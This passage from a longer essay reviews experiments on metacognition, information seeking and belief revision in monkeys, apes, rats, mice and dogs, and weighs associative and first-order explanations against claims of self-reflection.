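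*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports mixed results for capuchin monkeys. In one memory experiment, two capuchins skipped more tests as the delay grew, but they also accepted tests that they were very likely to fail. In another experiment, capuchins had to judge whether a box on a screen contained many dots or few, and they rarely used the "uncertain" button even when mistakes brought a penalty. They did better in an experiment in which a correct answer released food in a different room a few seconds later. To collect it, a monkey had to set off before learning whether it had been right. Some capuchins tended to go when they had answered correctly, though they were less precise than chimpanzees in a similar test.

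A bee's brain is much smaller than a capuchin's. If bees opt out sensibly and capuchins often don't, either the test measures different things in the two species, or passing it doesn't take much general capability.

### Avoiding hard trials without self-knowledge

The simplest rival explanation is associative learning, meaning that the animal has learned which stimuli or responses usually lead to reward. It may have learned to avoid certain stimuli because they rarely lead to reward.

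Suppose half the trials are easy, and an animal gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, and it gets 55% right. If it has to take every trial, it scores (95 + 55) / 2 = 75%. If it has learned to press the opt-out button whenever it sees a hard stimulus, it takes only the easy trials and scores 95%. The animal can produce this gap of 20 percentage points between chosen and forced trials just by learning which stimuli to avoid, so the gap does not by itself show self-knowledge.

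The animal doesn't have to avoid every hard trial either. If it skips 80% of the hard trials and 10% of the easy ones, it scores about 88% on the trials it takes, still well above 75%.

This explanation could account for the dolphin's results because the difficult tones were always the ones just below 2,100 hertz. The dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle after any of those tones without feeling unsure. Hampton suggests checking this by moving the whole task to a new range, such as 3,100 hertz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099. A dolphin that recognized its own uncertainty should opt out near the new border immediately, while one that had learned to avoid particular tones would have to learn again which ones to avoid.

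Researchers can also compare accuracy on trials an animal chose to take with accuracy on equally difficult trials it was forced to take. An animal that goes only by how a stimulus looks should do equally well on hard trials in both cases, getting, say, 55% right. If it got 80% right on the hard trials it accepted, it would seem to be using something else as well. Crystal's rats showed a gap of this kind, which is partly why their results looked promising in 2007.

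### Designs that rule out simple avoidance

Hampton distinguishes public cues, which anyone watching could use, from private ones, which only the animal has. A friend can predict about as well as you can whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. But to tell whether you remember the title of a particular book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. Only the use of private cues would show that an animal has access to its own mind.

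He describes three explanations that need no private cues. The animal may use the look or sound of the stimulus, as in the example with the hard trials. It may use its own behaviour, for instance by learning to opt out whenever it has been dithering between two answers. Or the responses may simply compete: a monkey that knows the answer reaches for it at once, while a monkey that doesn't know has time to drift towards the other button. Hampton judged how well four of the experiments deal with these explanations:

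| Experiment | Look or sound of the stimulus | The animal's own hesitation | Competition between responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin, 1995 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rats, 2007 | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Betting monkeys, 2007 | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Hampton's monkeys, 2001 | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton rated his own experiment highest, but his reasons are easy to check. His monkeys had to accept or decline before the test appeared, so they had no answers to hesitate over and no competing response to make. They saw new images every day, so they couldn't have learned to avoid particular pictures. He notes that a monkey might still have declined because it noticed, from its posture or general alertness, that it hadn't been paying attention. This explanation is narrow because the monkeys also declined when there was no image, which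 means the alertness would have to be a kind that only the appearance of an image sets off.

Later work used the same general method to test memory for the order of images rather than for single images. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys a list of images and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys declined more tests when the two images were close together in the list, which made the question harder, and they were again more accurate on the tests they chose to take.

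Testing whether betting transfers to new tasks is another safeguard. Kornell and colleagues first taught their macaques to bet on perceptual judgements, and the monkeys then bet sensibly right away on a new perceptual task and on a memory task. A monkey that had only learned which shapes were bad bets should have bet poorly when remembered pictures replaced the shapes. But in every kind of task, the monkeys took longer over answers that turned out wrong, so they could have followed the rule "bet low after a slow answer". This is why the table still lists hesitation as a possible explanation.

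Smith's group in 2006 and Couchman and colleagues in 2010 also made it harder for monkeys to learn from feedback. The monkeys got no feedback until they had completed a whole block of trials, and then the results arrived out of order. Englund and Beran give a four-trial example in *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*. A monkey gets the first trial right and the second wrong, opts out of the third and gets the fourth right. It then receives two pellets in a row, followed by a pause as the penalty for the mistake. The monkey has no way to tell which answer the pause was for, yet monkeys in these experiments still opted out in broadly sensible ways.

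Rearranged feedback weakens associative learning but doesn't make it impossible. With the success rates used earlier, answering a hard stimulus adds 0.45 expected mistakes to a block, and answering an easy one adds 0.05. Over thousands of trials, the monkey would get more pauses after blocks in which it answered more hard stimuli, and it could slowly learn that connection.

Englund and Beran put more weight on the monkeys' errors. Some monkeys opted out of densities they were good at judging and answered others they usually got wrong. Englund and Beran argue that the monkeys couldn't have done this if they were following each stimulus's history of rewards, but that it makes sense if they were following how difficult a trial felt. This argument seems too strong, because an animal trying to learn from scrambled feedback might well learn the wrong lesson.

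### Models that need no self-monitoring

Crystal eventually changed his mind about his own rats because of a mathematical model that Smith and his co-workers published in 2008, though Smith was one of the main defenders of animal metacognition. The model produces both signs of metacognition, more opting out on hard trials and higher accuracy on chosen trials, without any self-monitoring.

This explanation starts from the fact that a rat's perception of the same duration varies between trials. A 3.62-second noise, which counts as short, might seem to last 3 seconds on one trial and 4 seconds on another. If it seems to last 3 seconds, the rat has a strong tendency to answer "short", so it takes the test and gets it right. If it seems to last 4 seconds, the rat has only a weak tendency to give either answer, so it declines, which has a small, constant appeal because it always brings some reward.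 On a forced trial, the rat has to answer anyway and is often wrong. Its accuracy on the same noise is therefore higher when it can decline. This means that comparing trials of equal difficulty isn't a safe test of whether the rat knows it is uncertain.

According to Crystal, the same model can account for Hampton's monkeys if the strength of a fading memory replaces the perceived length of a noise. When there is no image to remember, no memory competes with the constant appeal of declining, so the model predicts that the monkey will decline. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, Le Pelley (2012) applied a different model, based on ordinary reinforcement learning, to the experiment by Couchman and colleagues. Crystal reports that models of this type reproduce the main patterns from Couchman's monkeys, Hampton's monkeys and the rats. He concludes that any new test of metacognition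 should first have to produce results that such models can't.

Smith has replied that a good fit doesn't show which process an animal used. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a macaque that judged boxes of dots at 60 levels of density over about 3,000 trials. An associative model with two adjustable numbers matched the macaque's choices to within two percentage points on average. But the paper also describes a model in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty, and that model needs only two adjustable numbers too. These are cut-off points, such as levels 28 and 32, and the monkey opts out whenever the box seems to fall between them. A more cautious monkey might use 24 and 36.

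The two models use nearly the same rule, in which the monkey opts out when the box appears to fall within a band around the middle. They differ only in why it opts out, so data from this task alone can do little to separate them. Smith and colleagues complain that journal editors and reviewers have nevertheless rejected metacognitive interpretations because an associative model fitted the data.

Crystal's demand for tests that associative models can't pass is reasonable, but so is Smith's complaint, since a model can reproduce an animal's choices and still be wrong. Better evidence would come from changing something inside the animal while keeping the task the same.

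### Disrupting memory and confidence separately

Researchers can disrupt an animal's memory directly to test whether its opt-out choices depend on what it sees. Subias and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the head disrupted a monkey's memory during an opt-out test, and the monkey still used the opt-out response appropriately. Nothing on the screen had changed, so the monkey can't have been relying on what it saw there. But only one monkey took part, and a response-strength model could also explain its behaviour, because a disrupted memory would produce a weaker tendency to choose an answer.

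When Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily switched off certain regions of monkeys' frontal cortex, the monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at betting on whether their answers were right. Several studies of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps with planning and control, found similar effects. These results are hard to explain with a simple response-strength model, in which the same strengths determine both the answer and the decision to opt out, so damaging them should harm both. The inactivation might instead have made the safe option less appealing, but then the monkeys should have bet high more often on both right and wrong answers.

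Giving monkeys a second mental task at the same time also made their judgements of uncertainty worse but didn't reduce their accuracy on the main task. If opting out were an automatic habit, the second task probably wouldn't disrupt it so much.

The most revealing of these studies, *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai et al., 2022), examined whether monkeys use their own hesitation as a cue, as the betting monkeys might have done. It measured confidence by how long a monkey was willing to wait for a possible reward. Normally, the time the monkeys took to answer didn't predict how long they waited, so they weren't using slowness as a sign of doubt. After the experimenters disturbed one part of the prefrontal cortex, slow answers did begin to affect the monkeys' waiting. The monkeys seem to have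 fallen back on a cue that an observer could also see when a private one became less reliable. Their confidence remained somewhat accurate throughout.

Monkeys' confidence can also be mistaken. In an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, the contrast of the images changed how confident monkeys were but not how often they were right, and people make similar mistakes. Subias and colleagues take the monkeys' error as a sign of real metacognition, because a monkey that only followed its past rewards should have ignored contrast. But contrast is a public cue, so the result fits poorly with Hampton's idea that only judgements based on private cues count as metacognition. Perhaps people's judgements of their own knowledge would often fail his standard too.

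Together, the brain experiments make a purely associative explanation of macaque behaviour look unlikely, but they don't show that a macaque knows it is uncertain.

### Risk, feelings and thoughts about one's own mind

The philosopher Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions and that conditioning can't explain everything they do, but he denies that the experiments show metacognition. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he distinguishes controlling a mental process from representing it. Attention, for example, controls what we see without being a thought about seeing. Likewise, the thought "the left line is longer" is about the lines, while "I am uncertain whether the left line is longer" is also about the thinker.

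Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that monkeys can pass opt-out tests by thinking only about the world. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult choice imagines pressing either answer, expects a boring pause, and feels bad about both options. When it imagines pressing the opt-out button, it expects the next trial and feels better. Its uncertainty affects these expectations, but it doesn't need to think about being uncertain.

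The capuchin experiments lend support to explanations based on risk. In the original test, a capuchin that guessed between two answers would still win half the time. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be more relaxed about risk than macaques. Beran and colleagues later gave capuchins six possible answers, which cut the success rate of guessing to about 17%, and the monkeys began to opt out usefully, though still rather rarely. This result fits a risk-based account very well, but it also fits an animal that knows when it is guessing and hadn't previously minded.

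Englund and Beran report another effect of risk in rhesus monkeys. In their experiment, each correct answer added one token to the monkey's bank, but one mistake emptied it. The monkey could "cash out" at any time, even with the next problem already on the screen. With *n* tokens banked, answering one more problem before cashing out is worthwhile only if *p*(*n* + 1) is greater than *n*, where *p* is the chance of answering correctly. That chance must be above 50% with one token and above 80% with four. As their banks filled, the monkeys cashed out on a wider range of difficult problems. Englund and Beran see this as a sign that monkeys keep track of their confidence as well as the stakes, but weighing a chance of success against a possible loss is also what Carruthers and Williams mean by judging risk.

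Experiments on people strengthen the argument, since people can report their confidence in words. Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out test modelled on those for monkeys, and also asked how sure they were of their answers. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the opt-out test but worse at reporting their confidence, and only the reports were related to how well people understood other minds. Carruthers and Williams conclude that people judge their own confidence partly by using the abilities they use to understand others, and that the opt-out test doesn't require this. A correlation near zero can also mean that one of the tests is poor at measuring differences between individuals,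 so the study gives reason to doubt that both tasks draw on the same self-monitoring but doesn't prove that they don't.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, takes a middle position, arguing that animals and young children have procedural metacognition. In her account, they feel confident or doubtful depending on how quickly and smoothly their minds handle a problem, and they learn from experience how far to trust that feeling. In one experiment she describes, children aged about three and a half rated their confidence in an answer on a scale of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for things they remembered than for things they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered correctly.

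Proust and Carruthers agree on much of what happens in these tests but disagree about whether a feeling about how one's own thinking is going counts as metacognition. If it does, monkeys very probably have metacognition. But a procedural ability separate from the declarative one is a much less plausible precursor to human self-reflection. As Carruthers and Williams point out, anyone who explains the missing correlation by saying that people have two unrelated kinds of metacognition can no longer treat the monkeys' kind as an early stage of ours.

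By 2019, according to Beran, most researchers had stopped arguing about whether simple association explained all the results, although Crystal remained sceptical. Hampton (2019), who had been cautious a decade earlier, wrote that some of the metacognition seen in monkeys appears to rest on private mental states. Subias and colleagues' December 2024 review describes a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. It adds that it is still very hard to tell an animal that is uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain. Englund and Beran think it may be impossible to know whether animals represent their mental states as mental states. So the dispute in 2025 and 2026 is mainly about what kind of self-monitoring monkeys and apes have, and less about whether they were merely conditioned.

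### What a pass shows about goals

At most, these experiments show that animals can recognize their own uncertainty about facts, such as whether a noise was short, for the rat, or whether it saw a certain picture, for the monkey. The experiments give neither animal a reason to doubt whether food is worth working for.

The rat should take the test when 6*p* is greater than 3, where *p* is its chance of being right. Metacognition could give it a better estimate of *p*. The 6 and the 3 represent what the rat wants, and they stay the same whether it takes the test or declines. Declining changes the rat's means, since it wants as many pellets as it can get either way. A paperclip maximiser could pass the same test if the experimenters rewarded it with paperclips, and it would be just as devoted to paperclips afterwards.

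The tests depend on the animal's goals staying the same. An experimenter can read a skipped trial as a sign of doubt only if the animal values the reward about as much as it did a minute earlier. A rat that had eaten its fill might also skip trials, regardless of how confident it was.

Monitoring one's own uncertainty could still be relevant to revising goals if it were part of a general ability to examine one's own mind, because that ability might extend to desires. The evidence from monkeys gives little support to this idea. Cai and colleagues found signs that monkeys monitor memory and perception separately. If their monitoring of perception doesn't fully carry over to memory, there is no obvious reason to expect them to monitor their desires.

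## Experiments on seeking information and revising beliefs

Instead of declining a hard trial, an animal in an information-seeking test can solve it by looking for the information it lacks before choosing. Other experiments give the animal new evidence after it has chosen, to see whether it changes its mind. These experiments test revision as well as uncertainty, although the animals revise a belief rather than a goal.

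### The tubes task

The best-known information-seeking test is the tubes task, which the psychologists Call and Carpenter published in 2001. An experimenter puts food into one of two tubes, and an ape can bend down and look inside them before choosing one. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (Jordan, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that great apes were much more likely to bend down when they hadn't seen where the food went.

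Looking takes a little effort, so a sensible ape shouldn't do it every time. Suppose that *p* is its chance of choosing correctly without looking, *V* is the value of the food and *c* is the effort of bending down, measured in the same units as *V*. Looking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *c*. If the food is worth 10 and the effort is 1, an ape that has seen nothing (*p* = 0.5) gets 5 more in food value on average by looking, so it should look. An ape that watched the food go in and is 95% sure of its memory gets only 0.5 more, so it should choose without looking. If the food is worth 30, the second ape gets 1.5 more and should look too.

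Call tested this idea in 2010. Melis and Monsó report in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (2023) that great apes double-checked the food's location when the stakes were high or when checking took little effort. The apes also checked less if the experimenter shook the tubes first, which presumably let them hear where the food was. An ape that checks again mainly when a mistake would matter more behaves as though it knows it might be wrong. But the apes may instead have searched more because better food excited them.

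Rhesus macaques passed the basic version of the task in 2004. They looked into the tubes when they hadn't seen the food go in and chose immediately when they had. This shows that macaques look selectively, but not that they weigh the stakes against the effort, as the apes seemed to.

Capuchins more often searched when they didn't need to. In an experiment by Basile and colleagues with four tubes, four of the five monkeys always searched, whether or not they had watched the experimenter hide the food. But the monkeys had received a lot of training in searching, and may have learned to search the tubes every time. Vining and Marsh later used two cups on a see-through shelf and gave their capuchins very little training. Two of the monkeys looked significantly more often when they hadn't seen where the food was.

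Even selective looking may not require self-monitoring. Kornell and colleagues, who ran the betting experiments with macaques, pointed out that an animal could follow the rule "search until you see food". It would look only when the food was out of sight, without registering that it lacked knowledge. A 2017 experiment by Bohn and colleagues makes this rule less plausible for apes. Chimpanzees and orangutans had to choose a tool for reaching food that was already in view, and they peeked over a barrier more often when they hadn't seen which tools were available.

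### Looking for the right thing

An animal that knows what information it lacks should look where it can find it. Jordan and colleagues tested this in nine capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo. The monkeys chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup had food in both compartments and the others had food in only one. A monkey could see into the upper compartments by standing up and into the lower ones, through a transparent stand, by crouching. On some trials the experimenter filled the upper compartments in view and the lower ones behind a screen, or the reverse. A monkey that knew which compartments it hadn't seen being filled should have crouched in the first case and stood up in the second.

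The capuchins looked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they didn't match the way they looked to the information they lacked. Looking in a suitable way didn't help them much either. They chose the best cup 58% of the time when they did so and 48% of the time when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the monkeys had started peering at the cups before the experimenter finished filling them, so some missed information they were supposed to have. A second experiment kept the cups too far away to peek into until everything was ready, but the monkeys searched no more strategically.

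A wrong choice in these experiments still earned some food, so in a third experiment it earned nothing. Sixteen capuchins chose among four cups, only one of which had both food inside and no lid. They could see the lids from above and the food from below. As before, the monkeys looked more when they needed to, but not in the right places. When the cups were hidden from normal view, they chose correctly 36% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They did keep looking on trials in which every cup contained food and only the lids mattered, which is evidence against the rule "search until you see food". Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that something is missing without knowing what it is.

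Mice seem even less selective about when they seek information. *Information-seeking behavior in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discriminations* (Hataji and Goto, November 2026) describes six mice that could either answer a visual problem on a touchscreen or ask for a hint first. The mice often made good use of the hints, and in one experiment they asked for more of them as the problem became harder. These results could suggest metacognition, but the mice also asked frequently when the correct answer was already visible, and they did not consistently ask more when the two options were identical and only a hint could show which was correct. Hataji and Goto suspect that habits from earlier training and competition between the available responses explain part of the behaviour.

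The apes, capuchins and mice each did a different task after different training, so these results don't justify ranking the species in that order. The mouse study also gives reason for caution about the other results, because the mice would have looked much more insightful if the experimenters had varied only the difficulty.

### Doubting a guess

Some psychologists think that animals don't represent alternatives. In Leahy and Carey's "minimal model", an animal that hasn't seen where the food is imagines it in one place and treats that guess as a fact, so it would have no reason to doubt the guess later.

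In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), an experimenter hid a whole grape under one of two cups, and a chimpanzee picked a cup. The experimenter then replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose between the half grape and the cup it had picked. If the chimpanzee had guessed, its cup held half a grape on average, the same amount it would get by switching. If it had seen the grape go under its cup, switching would leave it with half a grape less.

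Nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen the hiding and about 53% when they hadn't. All nine took it more often when they hadn't seen the hiding, though the size of the difference varied widely. In a second experiment, they never saw the hiding, and only the number of cups varied. They took the half grape on about 11% of trials with one cup and 37% with two, so they weren't just reacting to the screen. This result is hard to explain with the minimal model.

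Jones and Call also tested whether the chimpanzees would update a guess. After a chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter revealed what was under the other cup. If the grape was there, the chosen cup had to be empty, and the chimpanzees took the half grape 71% of the time. If nothing was there, the grape had to be under the chosen cup, and they took the half grape only 13% of the time. An earlier version had given weaker results, possibly because the half grape sat where the removed cup had been. One chimpanzee, Velu, still made no errors in that version's 24 trials.

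This is a basic form of belief revision. Jones and Call note that the chimpanzees may have been adjusting probabilities rather than reasoning by strict logic, but either way, what they thought was under one cup depended on what they learned about the other.

### When two views conflict

An animal that expects a grape under one cup and finds it under the other can simply revise its belief. When the conflicting evidence is only as strong as the evidence for the belief, the sensible response is to check again. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, give the example of someone who plans a trip to the beach because it is sunny, then sees the dog come in soaking wet. She might go to the window and look again.

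In the first study, 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds looked through windows into two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. The experimenter then rotated the boxes to show a second view. The two views agreed on some trials, but on others magnifying and shrinking lenses made the smaller reward look like the bigger one. Participants could peek in from the top before making a final choice. Apes and five-year-olds peeked more when the views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not.

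The second study used a partner instead of lenses. The participant saw the experimenter put a reward into one of two boxes, but a trick had changed where the reward appeared to be. A partner who could see inside then chose the opposite box. This time the three-year-olds, like the five-year-olds, checked more when the partner disagreed, but the 17 apes seemed not to respond to the disagreement.

Neither study alone found a statistically significant difference between how apes and children responded to conflict. The contrast comes from an analysis that pooled the two studies, in which apes were more sensitive to conflict between views than to conflict with a partner, and three-year-olds were the reverse. The result for apes was fairly weak (*p* = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in 100).

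O'Madagain and colleagues checked where participants looked first to test whether the apes compared their old belief with the new evidence or just found the second view puzzling. When the views conflicted, participants were more likely to start with the box they had originally chosen, which the new view counted against. O'Madagain and colleagues infer that participants had the old belief and the new evidence in mind together. A simpler habit of returning first to the box just chosen could also explain the order of the looks, but it would not explain the main result, that participants peeked more often after a conflict.

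The apes' indifference to their partners also has more than one explanation. O'Madagain and colleagues showed that apes did pay attention to a partner's choices. When an ape had no information of its own but could see that its partner did, it followed the partner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Children followed theirs about 90% of the time. The apes put little trust in a partner even when they had nothing else to go on, so it isn't surprising that they trusted what they had seen themselves over a partner's choice.

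### Weak clues, strong clues and a stone

The most ambitious experiments on belief revision in animals are reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford et al., *Science*, October 2025), which tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one container and chose between the containers. It then received a clue favouring the other container and chose again. The clues varied in strength. Seeing the food, for example, was a stronger clue than hearing something rattle.

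A chimpanzee that revises its beliefs rationally should switch its choice when a strong clue follows a weak one, but not when a weak clue follows a strong one. One that always follows the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always keeps its first choice would switch in neither. The 15 chimpanzees switched much more often when the strong clue came second. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports this difference in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52). Chance would produce differences that large less than once in a thousand times.

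Across the whole series, the chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as non-rational ones, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025). That means roughly 67% to 75% of their choices were rational.

404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes two further experiments on what the chimpanzees did with clues they hadn't acted on. In one, they saw a box with strong evidence of food, a box with weak evidence and an empty box. When the experimenter took away the first box, they mostly chose the second, so they had not forgotten the weak evidence. In the other, the experimenter either repeated an old clue, for example by shaking the same box again, or gave a new one, such as dropping a second piece of food into the box. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after a new clue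 than after a repeated one, which would not happen if they were only counting clues.

The last experiment used undermining defeaters, which weaken the ground for a belief without supporting a rival belief. In the sound version, a chimpanzee heard a rattle from a container and chose it. The experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a good reason to expect food. The rattle remained as good a clue as before if the experimenter took out a leaf, which couldn't have made the noise. In the sight version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a clear screen.

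The 22 chimpanzees in this experiment switched containers significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, *p* < 0.001), and the effect was about the same for sounds and sights. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that nobody had really believed the chimpanzees would manage it. In an earlier study, Schleihauf's group found that four- and five-year-old children were similarly sensitive to learning that their reason for a belief was a bad one.

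The conference abstract also describes a newer experiment that qualifies the 2022 finding about partners. Twenty-two chimpanzees made a choice with or without evidence, then saw a competitor choose the opposite location, also with or without evidence. They switched more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round (*z* = 2.02, *p* = 0.043). So chimpanzees don't always ignore disagreement. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because the apes in that study had watched the reward go into a box and had good reason to stick with it, and because the study measured rechecking rather than switching. The new effect is small, and the reported comparison changes both the chimpanzee's evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee that sticks with what it has seen but readily changes its guesses would show much the same difference even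 if it ignored what the competitor knew.

### Thinking about evidence, or only about boxes

Schleihauf and colleagues believe that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence as part of a reflective process. Engelmann told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that it is "very hard to explain the chimps' behavior without appealing to some notion of reflection". Christopher Krupenye, an animal-mind researcher not involved in the study, agreed but took no position on what the chimpanzees' reflection consists of. They might think mostly in pictures, for example.

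Philosophers had already picked out undermining defeaters, meaning evidence that the grounds for a belief are unreliable, as the crucial test of whether an animal reflects on its reasons. Melis and Monsó distinguish between responding to evidence and thinking about it. A gazelle that believes a waterhole is safe, then hears a rustle in the bushes and runs, has replaced one belief with another, but it may not have thought about its reasons. Melis and Monsó call this unreflective and think many animals can do it. But someone who learns that a witness is unreliable has learned nothing directly about what happened. Melis and Monsó think she can respond properly only by judging that the testimony is poor evidence, and that an animal that did the equivalent would be reflecting on its reasons.

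In *Doxastic Revision in Non-Human Animals*, Danon and Kalpokas (2023) offer a less demanding account, the first-order model. On this model, an animal rejects one belief and accepts another for a reason, not by blind reflex, but it doesn't think about its beliefs or need a concept of belief, truth or evidence. Danon and Kalpokas suggest that great apes may revise their beliefs in this way. Melis (2026) describes a similar case in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. A chimpanzee guesses that food is in a certain cup, sees that the cup is empty and drops the guess. It doesn't need to think that its guess was inaccurate, because all its thoughts are about the cup.

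The first-order model can arguably account for the effect of the stone, if chimpanzees understand what makes things rattle. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, food always rattles, and one box in ten contains a stone, whether or not it also contains food. Hearing a rattle raises the chance of food in that box from 50% to about 91%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91. Once the stone appears, the chance drops back to 50%, because the box would have rattled with or without food. A leaf would not have made the noise, so finding one leaves the chance at 91%. Every step in this calculation is about food, stones and noises. The chimpanzee could think "the stone made that noise" and lose confidence in the box without thinking "my reason for believing there was food in the box was a bad one".

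The two thoughts are so closely related that we may not be able to tell them apart from behaviour. Someone could reply that, for a chimpanzee, treating the stone as the cause of the noise amounts to seeing that the noise was bad evidence. This is much like the dispute over opt-out tests, which Carruthers argues monkeys can pass by thinking only about the world.

The anthropologist Brian Hare welcomed the *Science* experiments in a commentary in the same issue, *Chimpanzees are natural scientists* (Hare, 2025). Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are more doubtful. Most of their paper concerns older experiments, including one in which a person pointed dogs to food reliably, then misled them on some trials, then became reliable again. In the final stage, the dogs tended to stop following that person but would follow a newcomer. Melis and Monsó had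 suggested that the dogs judged the first person unreliable. Niederl and Virányi reply that walking to several empty containers on this person's advice could have weakened the dogs' association between the person's pointing and food.

They call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal learns that a source is misleading only through being misled by it, experimenters can't tell whether the animal has judged the source unreliable or has just been disappointed repeatedly. In a footnote, Niederl and Virányi say that essentially the same problem "arguably" applies to the study by Schleihauf and colleagues, because the new evidence overrode the chimpanzees' earlier evidence instead of undermining it. A chimpanzee that expects an apple and sees a stone may just conclude that this box contains no apple.

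The leaf condition partly answers that complaint. A leaf is inedible too, so a chimpanzee that switched whenever something inedible came out of the box should have switched about as often after a leaf as after a stone. The chimpanzees seem to have connected the stone with the noise, which takes some causal understanding. But the leaf condition can't show that they also thought about their evidence as evidence, so the first-order model remains a possible explanation.

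Niederl and Virányi propose a cleaner test. An animal would learn three things separately: that two tunnels lead to food, that one of them is opaque, and that a certain person competes with it for food. The opaque tunnel has an advantage only when the competitor is watching. An animal that chose it the first time the competitor watched could not have learned to combine these facts by trial and error.

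### Dogs, pigs and two-year-olds

In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), Blakey, Rafetseder, Melis, Virányi and colleagues had already tried to get around the problem of learned associations by changing the evidence while keeping the source the same. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Two people took turns indicating which of two screens hid a reward. One was always right and the other was right half the time. Both signalled first by crouching behind a screen, later by lifting a container above it, and finally by making a sound. A subject that had worked out that the less accurate person was unreliable should have been suspicious the first time that person used a new signal.

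None of the three groups told the two people apart. All three followed both people less as the experiment went on, and the children showed the steepest decline. When the two people later competed for the subject's attention in four new situations, subjects chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time. Blakey and colleagues say the decline might mean that subjects had come to distrust both people or had become unsure what to do.

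In the first part of the experiment, subjects had little reason to distinguish the reliable person from the unreliable one. With two screens, they had a 50% chance of a reward whether they followed or ignored the unreliable person's signals. In two of the later situations, the reliable person's side always held the reward and the other side held it only half the time. Preferring the reliable person's side would have earned subjects more rewards, but they still showed no preference.

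The young humans did no better than the dogs and pigs, so this result doesn't show that those animals lack an ability humans have. It also doesn't show that chimpanzees are ahead of dogs, because chimpanzees didn't do this task and dogs haven't done the one with the rattling stone. Engelmann told 404 Media in 2025 that his group was repeating the chimpanzee experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and children. Testing several species with a single procedure would be much more informative than the present collection of experiments.

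### The chimpanzee always wants the food

Even if the most generous reading of the chimpanzee experiments is correct, the animals revised only their beliefs about where the food was. Their goal stayed the same, as in the opt-out tests. They wanted the food in every trial, and the stone gave them a reason to leave a box but no reason to stop wanting apples.

The dispute about reflection has some bearing on goals, because the ability to examine a reason for a belief and judge it inadequate would also be useful for examining a reason for a desire. If the first-order model is right, chimpanzees haven't shown that they can examine even their reasons for beliefs.

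But applying such an ability to a final goal would be a further step, and it is hard to say what an equivalent experiment would be. The chimpanzee believed there was food in the box because it heard a noise, which turned out to have another cause. Its wish to eat doesn't seem to depend on similar evidence that an experimenter could discredit. If it discovered that an apple was rotten, it might well stop wanting that apple, but it would have learned something about the apple without finding any fault in its wish to eat.

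## Experiments on changing desires, self-control and planning

Experimenters can change what an animal wants, as well as what it believes, by putting it off a whole type of food rather than just one rotten apple. In other experiments, animals resist a temptation or prepare for a need they don't have yet. These studies come closer to goal revision than the tests of uncertainty and belief do.

### Putting a rat off its food

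Outcome devaluation means lowering the worth of a reward and then testing whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the original experiments on hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and the others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it.
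3. All the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

The rats that had gone off the food they had earned pressed the lever less. Feeling unwell can't explain this, because both groups had come to dislike a food equally strongly. The rats also couldn't have learned during the last stage that the lever now produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. They seem to have combined their knowledge that pressing brings this food with their knowledge that the food is no longer worth having.

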